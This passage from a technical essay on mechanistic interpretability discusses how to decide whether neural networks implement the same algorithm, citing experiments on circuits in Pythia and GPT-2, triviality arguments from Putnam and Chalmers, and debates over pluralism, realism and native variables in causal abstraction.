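4. Repeat the first three steps $n$ times and report $1-|s/n-1|$.

Two sets of activations count as similar if a linear map can predict each from the other with little error. If the networks run the same algorithm, each should be no more similar to its own variant than to the other network. Each comparison then goes either way about half the time, so $s/n$ and the score are both about 1. If they run different algorithms, each network should always be more similar to its own variant, which makes $s/n$ equal to 2 and the score 0.

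To test the method on known algorithms, they used the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand. Four sort the list and then check it in different ways, such as testing whether odd and even numbers alternate, and the other two look for duplicates. They compiled each algorithm into a transformer, then trained 100 variants of each transformer to preserve its algorithm. The variants had two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate.

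Networks with the same algorithm scored high and networks with different algorithms scored low. The average was 0.43 within the sorting group but only 0.01 between a sorting algorithm and a duplicate-finding one. The score therefore seems to reflect degrees of similarity, but the definition doesn't determine whether a score of 0.43 indicates one algorithm or several.

They also applied it to GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of identifying the right name. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. These scores agree with the earlier studies, but models in a family share their design and training data, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they run. The hand-written algorithms are stronger evidence because their variants differed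 greatly in size.

Sun and Toneva also define the distance between two algorithms as how far an implementation of one can be from the nearest implementation of the other. Under several assumptions, they prove upper and lower bounds on this distance based on how similar two networks' activations are. The upper bound grows with the variety of networks that can implement each algorithm, so similar activations guarantee little about the distance when an algorithm is very abstract.

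### Why the level of detail has to be fixed

It might seem better to define sameness without choosing a level of detail, since people usually think of an algorithm as independent of how anyone describes it. Sun and Toneva prove that this doesn't work. If two networks give the same outputs and we may choose any level, we can always make them match in at least two ways:

- We can describe each network as a single step from input to output. The two descriptions are then identical.
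- We can build a larger network that runs both circuits side by side and averages their outputs. Both circuits are then abstractions of the same network.

If each circuit also has at least one variable that affects nothing, there is a one-to-one translation between the circuits themselves. Any list of real numbers can be encoded in a single real number, so an unused variable can hold a coded copy of all the others.

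The four-neuron XOR network is an example of the second construction. Interchange interventions showed that none of its circuits is a full account. The proof avoids this problem by counting only interventions on the input and the output, which is allowed when the choice of level is unrestricted.

A definition without a fixed level therefore treats all networks with the same outputs as running the same algorithm. It would count the six algorithms for checking lists as one, and do the same for all the ways of computing XOR. In Congruity, the researcher sets the level by choosing how to alter the networks to make variants. Sun and Toneva note that surprisingly little research has examined how to make this choice.

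### Different circuits for the same job

Researchers usually compare circuits rather than complete algorithms, and circuits can differ for reasons largely unrelated to the algorithm. Bayat Makou and colleagues showed this by changing only how common the words in a prompt were. Each prompt had six words, then ten unrelated words, and then repeated the first five. The model had to continue with the sixth.

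The study used words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed set. For each of these five sets, ACDC extracted one circuit from each of three separate samples of prompts. Repeating this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters gave 75 circuits. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were consistently larger, which could suggest that the models have special machinery for rare words.

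The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. They also took the connections common to all five kinds of prompt as a core, and added to it the connections found only for one kind. The last column below compares how much this raised accuracy on the other kinds with how much it raised accuracy on that one.

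| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on other prompts, as a share of gain on own band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97.0% |

Two circuits for the same band overlapped only slightly more than circuits for different bands, so most of the variation came from how the circuits were extracted. The connections that seemed special to one band helped almost as much on the others. In the four larger models, the connections found for at least three of the five kinds of prompt recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the core lacked. Interchange interventions on the full models worked about equally well within and between bands, with an IIA of at least 0.94 in the larger models.

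A second experiment checked that these tests could detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or look up the answer in a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. In six models, removing attention heads damaged only the copying, and removing MLPs damaged only the lookup. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211 on average, compared with 0.789 for circuits for the same rule. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

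How researchers evaluate a circuit also affects how many different circuits they find. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, whereas a stricter evaluation keeps only the connections the search selected. In Pythia-1.4B, the core was about 12% accurate under the strict evaluation and about 97% under the lenient one. The lenient evaluation can't distinguish circuits that have the same components but different connections, so researchers who use it may find one circuit where the strict evaluation would reveal several.

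Bayat Makou and colleagues describe their circuits as implementing the same computation, but the transfer tests alone don't show this, because the sum and difference circuits for XOR would also pass such tests despite using different formulas. The stronger evidence for a single mechanism is that the circuits share the attention heads known to do this kind of copying. All the heads labelled as copying heads in Pythia-1B, and seven of eight in Pythia-410M, belong to the core. The study compared only connections between whole components, so it could have missed differences at particular token positions or within a component.

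### How many explanations are left?

Ignoring differences in location would reduce the 159 assignments for one XOR network to at most two explanations, one for each algorithm. This count is probably more useful for predicting how the network responds to new inputs, but editing the network still requires knowing where each variable is.

If we treat interpretations that differ only in the names of their values as the same, we can eliminate most of the eight interpretations of the difference circuit. In language models, testing circuits on each other's inputs eliminates many apparent rivals, provided that the circuits also share the components that produce the behavior.

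Under all of these rules, Alice's and Bob's algorithms are different, because their variables carry different information about the input. The two circuits that store different combinations of the same equalities run either one algorithm or two, depending on which maps we allow. Whether clock and pizza networks run the same algorithm likewise depends on how much detail we compare them in.

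## Is it a defect that several algorithms describe one network?

Stricter tests and a rule for when two algorithms count as the same eliminate many rival explanations, but some pairs remain, such as Alice's and Bob's algorithms for XOR. Researchers disagree about whether this matters. Much of their disagreement follows from a similar dispute philosophers had decades earlier about physical objects in general.

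### A rock that runs every program

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a rock implements every finite automaton, that is, every machine that moves between a finite number of states by fixed rules. He was arguing against functionalism, the view that anything that runs the right program has a mind. If rocks run every program, functionalism implies that rocks have minds.

*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) goes through the argument in detail, using a machine that alternates between states A and B and a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock's exact physical state never repeats, because radiation and other outside influences keep changing it. We can call its states during the first minute $s_1$, those during the second $s_2$, and so on up to $s_7$. If A stands for "$s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$" and B for "$s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$", the rock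 goes through ABABABA, as the machine does. The same method works for any other sequence of states. Shagrir, in *computation implementation cognition*, recounts a similar claim by John Searle, that the wall behind him implemented the word processor WordStar.

Chalmers replied that Putnam's mapping covers only what happened in those seven minutes. To implement a machine, a system must also make the right transitions in circumstances that didn't arise. If the rock had been slightly warmer at 12:03, its next state might not have counted as B. The mapping also leaves out any states of the machine that this run didn't reach.

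This requirement is easy to meet. Suppose one machine outputs 0 whatever number it receives, and another checks whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 anyway. We can give the simple machine a list on which it records its inputs, and a dial whose settings stand for different starting states. For every possible list, we check for primes ourselves, work out which state the prime-checker would be in after those inputs, and map the list to that state. The simple machine now goes through the right states for any inputs, including ones it never receives. Chalmers calls this result counterintuitive, since the simple machine never checks whether anything is prime.

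Theorem 1, on unrestricted alignment maps, works in much the same way. It mainly requires that the network give the right answers and that its layers keep all the information about the input. The simple machine with its list meets both requirements.

### Why requiring structure doesn't stop the theorem

To exclude such cases, Chalmers required each state to consist of several components, each in its own region of the physical system, with rules specifying how every component depends on the others. The system must follow these rules even when someone sets the components to values that don't normally occur together.

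Keeping a list then takes an enormous amount of storage, because each component needs a complete record of all the components at the previous step. With three components, the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about $5\times10^{47}$ times as long. No realistic physical system could store them, and Chalmers concluded that only systems with the right causal organisation implement a complex program.

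Causal abstraction already includes both of these requirements, because an algorithm has separate variables and the network has to match it under interventions that combine values from different inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore see the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones, although Sutter and colleagues don't connect it to that debate.

The theorem still holds because causal abstraction drops the requirement of separate regions. Chalmers warned that if each component's value can be an arbitrary function of the whole system, the extra structure means nothing. An unrestricted alignment map allows this. It gives each variable its own coordinate, but that coordinate can depend on every neuron in the layer. In the theorem's proof, every coordinate holds a label for the layer's whole state, much as every component of the tripling machine holds a full record.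 Here the records don't outgrow the system, because a single real number can encode a label of any length and the network has a fixed number of layers.

We could restore the missing requirement by insisting that each variable have its own neurons, but trained networks rarely meet that standard. Chalmers also suspected that requiring separate regions might be too strict. A computer with virtual memory, for example, can keep a program's variable in different places at different times. Another suggestion was to require a single uniform mechanism for each step of the program, rather than a long list of special cases. Restricting alignment maps to linear functions has a similar effect, since the same formula then governs every exchange. This restriction rules out lookup tables, but parasite features also follow a single formula, so uniformity doesn't guarantee that the network itself connects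 the two directions.

Some philosophers deny that counterfactuals should matter at all. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* is a rejoinder to Chalmers on this point. Tim Maudlin raised a related puzzle about whether blocking an idle connection could change someone's conscious experience. These objections have little force against explanations of a network's behaviour, because much of what researchers want to know is what the network would do in other circumstances.

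A system can implement several programs without implementing every program, and Chalmers considers this commonplace. A computer can run several programs at once, and a brain probably implements different automata at different levels of detail. We can choose between these descriptions according to our purposes, and each is still objectively correct. Shagrir, however, argues that cases of simultaneous implementation undermine the thesis that running the right program is enough for having a mind. An explanation of a network doesn't have to settle how many minds there are, so several correct descriptions may be acceptable, depending on what people want to do with them.

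### Explanations as tools for control

Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic response, in which it doesn't matter how many explanations there are as long as they are useful. An explanation has to predict behaviour, allow control or help with decisions, but it doesn't have to be the only true one.

Constructive empiricism, a related position in philosophy, is Bas van Fraassen's view that a scientific theory should get the observable facts right and need not describe what lies behind them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies it to sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into features. On this view, researchers can use the features to predict and steer the network without claiming to have found its real concepts, as long as they are honest about what the features have been shown to do.

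Méloux et al. cite Wu et al.'s defence of DAS against Makelov et al. as an example of the pragmatic option. Wu et al. judge an explanation by how well it lets them control the network, and they take a perfect IIA to show that the explanation is faithful "under the set of interventions we perform". But their defence isn't purely pragmatic, because they also argue that the disputed directions are real facts about the network, including in the three-neuron example, where the hidden layer is $(x,0,x)$ and the output is $2h_2+h_3$.

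To see their point, rotate the first two neurons into new coordinates, $d=(h_1+h_2)/\sqrt2$ and $e=(h_1-h_2)/\sqrt2$. The output becomes

$$y=\sqrt2\,d-\sqrt2\,e+h_3,$$

which on an ordinary input is $x-x+x$. The network therefore has two positive copies of the input, one in $d$ and one in $h_3$, while $e$ cancels one of them. Wu and colleagues call this a case of multiple abstraction, since the network can be seen as copying its input in two different ways.

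The choice of explanation doesn't matter for a single edit. If the base input is 1 and the source is 5, replacing either $d$ or $h_3$ gives an output of 5. But replacing both gives $5-1+5=9$. The choice also matters when shrinking the network. Someone who thinks the input travels through $d$ might delete $h_3$, after which the output is always 0. Deleting $h_1$ and $h_2$ instead doesn't change the output. So a perfect score on one kind of edit doesn't make an explanation safe to use for another.

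Alice's and Bob's explanations don't mislead anyone like this, but they suggest different edits. Suppose we edit the XOR network by holding one variable fixed on every input.

| Variable | Network's behaviour with the variable held at 0 | Held at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's "$a$ but not $b$" | Yes only for (0, 1) | Always yes |
| Alice's "$b$ but not $a$" | Yes only for (1, 0) | Always yes |
| Bob's "not both" | Always no | Yes unless both inputs are 0 |
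| Bob's "at least one" | Always no | Yes unless both inputs are 1 |

If we want the network to answer yes when both inputs are 1, and otherwise behave as before, we can hold Bob's "not both" variable at 1. No single edit to Alice's variables does this. If we want the network to answer yes only for (0, 1), we need to edit one of Alice's variables. Each student correctly predicts the effects of these edits, so we can't choose between them on accuracy. The pragmatic position works well here, because the choice depends on the job and we can keep both explanations.

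### Should we expect several correct descriptions?

Other sciences also have more than one description of the same system. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, which has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation. For a weight of mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, the Lagrangian version uses the weight's position $x$ and velocity $v$, while the Hamiltonian version uses its position and momentum $p$:

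$$L=\tfrac12mv^2-\tfrac12kx^2,\qquad H=\frac{p^2}{2m}+\tfrac12kx^2.$$

In the first, the equation of motion follows from a principle about the whole path, and in the second it follows from rules for how position and momentum change from moment to moment. Both imply that the weight's mass times its acceleration equals $-kx$, so no measurement of its motion can favour one over the other. Philosophers call this contrastive underdetermination. Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations of networks might be underdetermined too.

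The analogy suits some rival explanations better than others. Velocity and momentum can be computed from each other using $p=mv$, but neither Alice's nor Bob's variables can be computed from the other's. Many of the other rivals seemed equal only because researchers had not yet run an experiment that distinguishes them. For example, one interchange intervention refutes the claim that the four-neuron XOR network uses only its sum circuit.

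*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* describes underdetermination as a structural feature of inference from finite evidence rather than a failure of method. That is true, but researchers can usually collect more evidence about a network, often with little effort. They have reason to accept two explanations as equally good only once they can't think of an experiment that would distinguish them.

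Descriptions at different levels of detail are a simpler case. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) criticises the assumption that a network has one true decomposition, independent of what anyone wants to explain. Biologists describe mechanisms at many levels without having to treat the lower ones as more real. The paper recommends explanatory pluralism, which means using several models for different purposes, even if they divide the system up differently.

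The level of description we choose can affect an edit even when the descriptions don't conflict. Suppose we want a network for hierarchical equality to treat the last two items as equal, whatever they are. The algorithm with both equalities has a variable for that comparison, $B_2$, and the left-equality algorithm doesn't. Both can be correct, so we use the more detailed one. If we want to change only the first comparison, we can use either.

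The results of Méloux and colleagues are still a problem, because the explanations they counted have the same purpose and level of detail. Pluralists therefore need a way to decide which explanations at one level are acceptable. The philosopher Hasok Chang accepts any number of frameworks as long as each is useful. *The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation* (2026) argues that this is too permissive and proposes a "constrained pluralism". This view allows several descriptions only if the lower-level theory leaves open how to group the system's states and each description meets fixed standards of completeness.

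For a neural network, the first of these conditions excludes very little. The weights determine every activation but not how to group activations into variables, and Theorem 1 shows how much freedom that leaves. The standards of completeness would therefore have to exclude most of what needs excluding. For instance, if they required an explanation to account for everything that affects the output, they would exclude only the sum circuit and allow both Alice's and Bob's algorithms.

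### Does the network contain its own explanation?

Many researchers want more than a useful description. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that a network that has learned to generalise already contains an explanation of its behaviour that researchers can discover. This "ur-explanation" consists of the computations the network performs on its learned representations. A researcher's explanation is "explanatorily faithful" if it matches the network's activations at each layer, not just its final answers.

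On this view, having several incompatible explanations is a defect, because at most one can match the ur-explanation. An appendix in the longer version of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that the ur-explanation is real and unique. It adapts the no-miracles argument, which Putnam used to defend the reality of unobservable things such as electrons:

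1. Successful networks make accurate predictions about new data. This would be a miracle if their internal structure had nothing to do with the structure of the world, so they must contain genuine explanations.
2. Suppose a researcher's explanation accurately predicts the activations at each layer, and those activations count as representations. This would also be a miracle if the explanation were far from the network's own.

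These steps support the existence of an ur-explanation much better than its uniqueness. Alice's and Bob's explanations both make accurate predictions. If only one of them is the network's own, the other succeeds without being true, which we should not expect to happen routinely, according to the argument. If both are true, the ur-explanation isn't unique at their level of detail.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that an explanation must match the activations, a stricter test than matching the outputs. But each student's variables have the same values on two inputs that produce different activations in the three hidden neurons, so they don't fully determine the layer. To match the activations exactly, we would need a third description, in which the network stores $a$, $b$ and "both".

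That description just lists what the three neurons do. In general, requiring a closer match favours more detailed explanations, and the closest match is a record of every arithmetic operation. The longer version calls this record the straightforward explanation but says it is usually not a good one, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. A unique explanation is easiest to get at this level of detail, which is also the least helpful to people.

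Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on who wants it. People start with different concepts, and someone who needs a safety guarantee requires more precision than someone who wants to steer a model roughly. They quote a remark that a network can only be interpreted at a given scale of precision, and add that people must also choose how to measure precision. This leaves room for a weaker form of realism, in which a network has one mechanism and many correct but partial descriptions.

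The permutation networks are the best evidence for this weaker view. A later team, which included Jaburi, found a structure that reconciled the two published algorithms. People who needed only to predict the networks' answers could have used either algorithm without looking further. Treating the disagreement as a problem led to a better explanation, although that explanation held for only about half of the networks.

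Realists also have stricter standards for variables. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions, from earlier work by Jacqueline Harding, for activations to represent a property:

- They carry information about the property.
- The network uses that information, so its performance falls when a researcher removes it.
- They can misrepresent the property, so that transferring activations from another input makes the network treat the property as present when it is absent.

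The supposed carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B meets the first condition but probably not the second, since removing its plane barely affected the model's sums. Someone can still use the plane to change Llama's answers by 10, but would need better evidence to claim that Llama carries the 1 as people do. These conditions don't help with Alice and Bob, though, because both students' variables meet all three.

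### Did the network learn a rule?

The difference between control and truth matters most when researchers claim that a network has learned a rule instead of memorising answers. Sutter and colleagues got a perfect IIA on language models with random weights, which had neither learned a rule nor memorised answers. Their nonlinear maps gave them complete control over the models' answers in the test, so the explanation worked by a purely pragmatic standard, but it was no evidence of what the models had learned.

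Interchange interventions also can't refute memorisation in general. Suppose the claim is that a network recognises the whole input and then produces a stored answer. The matching intervention replaces all of a layer's activations with those from the source input. If all the information passes through that layer and the network solves the task, it will always give the right answer for the source, as the description predicts, so the description's IIA is 1. But the description is coarse enough to also fit a network that follows a rule, because exchanging whole layers doesn't show how the later layers produce the answer.

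For this kind of claim, it often doesn't matter which rule is correct. For example, both published algorithms for permutations rely on the structure of the group. If they were the only candidates, we could conclude that the network hadn't just memorised a table, even without knowing which algorithm it used. Either way, we would also expect it to handle combinations missing from its training data. Having several candidates is a defect here only if those remaining include both a rule and a table.

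### When implementation is cheap

Geiger, Harding and Icard combine parts of these positions by separating implementation from explanation. They accept that if any alignment map is allowed, a network implements every algorithm that fits. They don't think this refutes causal abstraction, because they find a minimal notion of implementation useful. But they hold that a claim of implementation can be true without explaining much.

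They accept the minimal notion because it provides control. For any what-if question about the algorithm, some intervention on the network gives the matching result, and we can change one variable while leaving the rest alone. In practice, we also need a map that works on new inputs, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. They compare the theorem to Conant and Ashby's 1970 result that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Results of this kind let us infer an internal structure from success at a task, but they don't show how that structure appears inside the system.

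Geiger and colleagues find it hard to see what more anyone could want if the aim were to explain one fixed behaviour of one network at one moment. But people usually want to know what the network will do on untried inputs or after further training, and few tasks have precise boundaries. An algorithm can help predict this only if its variables are "native to how the system works". Otherwise, there is little reason to expect a new input to give the variables the right values.

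Their two circuits for hierarchical equality can show the difference. The usual algorithm compares $B_1$ with $B_2$, whereas the second circuit computes the final answer, $D_2$, directly from all four items. Suppose a network uses the second circuit and stores $D_2$ as a table, with one entry for each combination of items. The usual algorithm still gets perfect IIA with a nonlinear alignment map.

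Now suppose we replace the last two items with arrows that point up or down. We retrain the network on the eight of the 16 combinations in which the first two items match.

- If the network really computes $B_2$, it only has to learn when two arrows match. It can then combine this with either value of $B_1$ and should get all 16 combinations right.
- If it uses a table, it has learned eight entries and has nothing for the other eight. If it guesses those, it will get about 12 of the 16 right.

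Before the retraining, the two explanations were equally accurate. But a team that believed the usual algorithm would stop collecting examples after the first eight combinations, while a team that believed the table would collect the rest. Real retraining would be more complicated because it could change how the network computes its answer, but a native variable matters for decisions like this.

If Alice and Bob read their algorithms' quantities from the network on a new input, they will always predict the same answer, because the last step of both algorithms tests the same inequality in the neurons' activations, $k_1+k_2-2k_3>\tfrac12$. The choice between the algorithms matters for editing the network but not for this kind of forecast.

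Some evidence suggests that native variables exist and are useful. Huang and colleagues used variables located with linear maps to predict whether Llama would answer unfamiliar prompts correctly. Geiger and colleagues cite suggestive evidence that networks start to generalise when organised procedures replace memorised answers in their hidden layers. They add that people tend to propose short, general algorithms, and that an effective learner may find similar ones because a short description of a task often captures what its examples have in common.

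The position's weakness is that nobody has an independent test for whether a variable is native. Geiger and colleagues think linearity may be part of the answer, but they expect some networks to use more complicated representations and the right restrictions to vary between systems and tasks. If "native" only means "good at predicting new behaviour", we can't know which variables are native until we have used them to predict new behaviour successfully. Researchers can still work with this definition by choosing a map on one set of inputs and testing its predictions on another.

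Those forecasts should be about what the network does without intervention. Parasite features can pass tests on new inputs if the tests involve only interventions. In Pythia-1B, a map that tied verbs to the subject's gender passed intervention tests on new sentences. But the gender rule fails to predict what the model writes on its own when the subject is one woman.

The carry variable in Llama is harder to test because Llama's answers almost always agree with the addition algorithm's. The useful cases are the few sums that Llama gets wrong by exactly 10. If Llama reads the carry from the plane that the alignment map found, the plane should often show the wrong carry on those sums. There is no particular reason to expect this if Llama never reads the plane.
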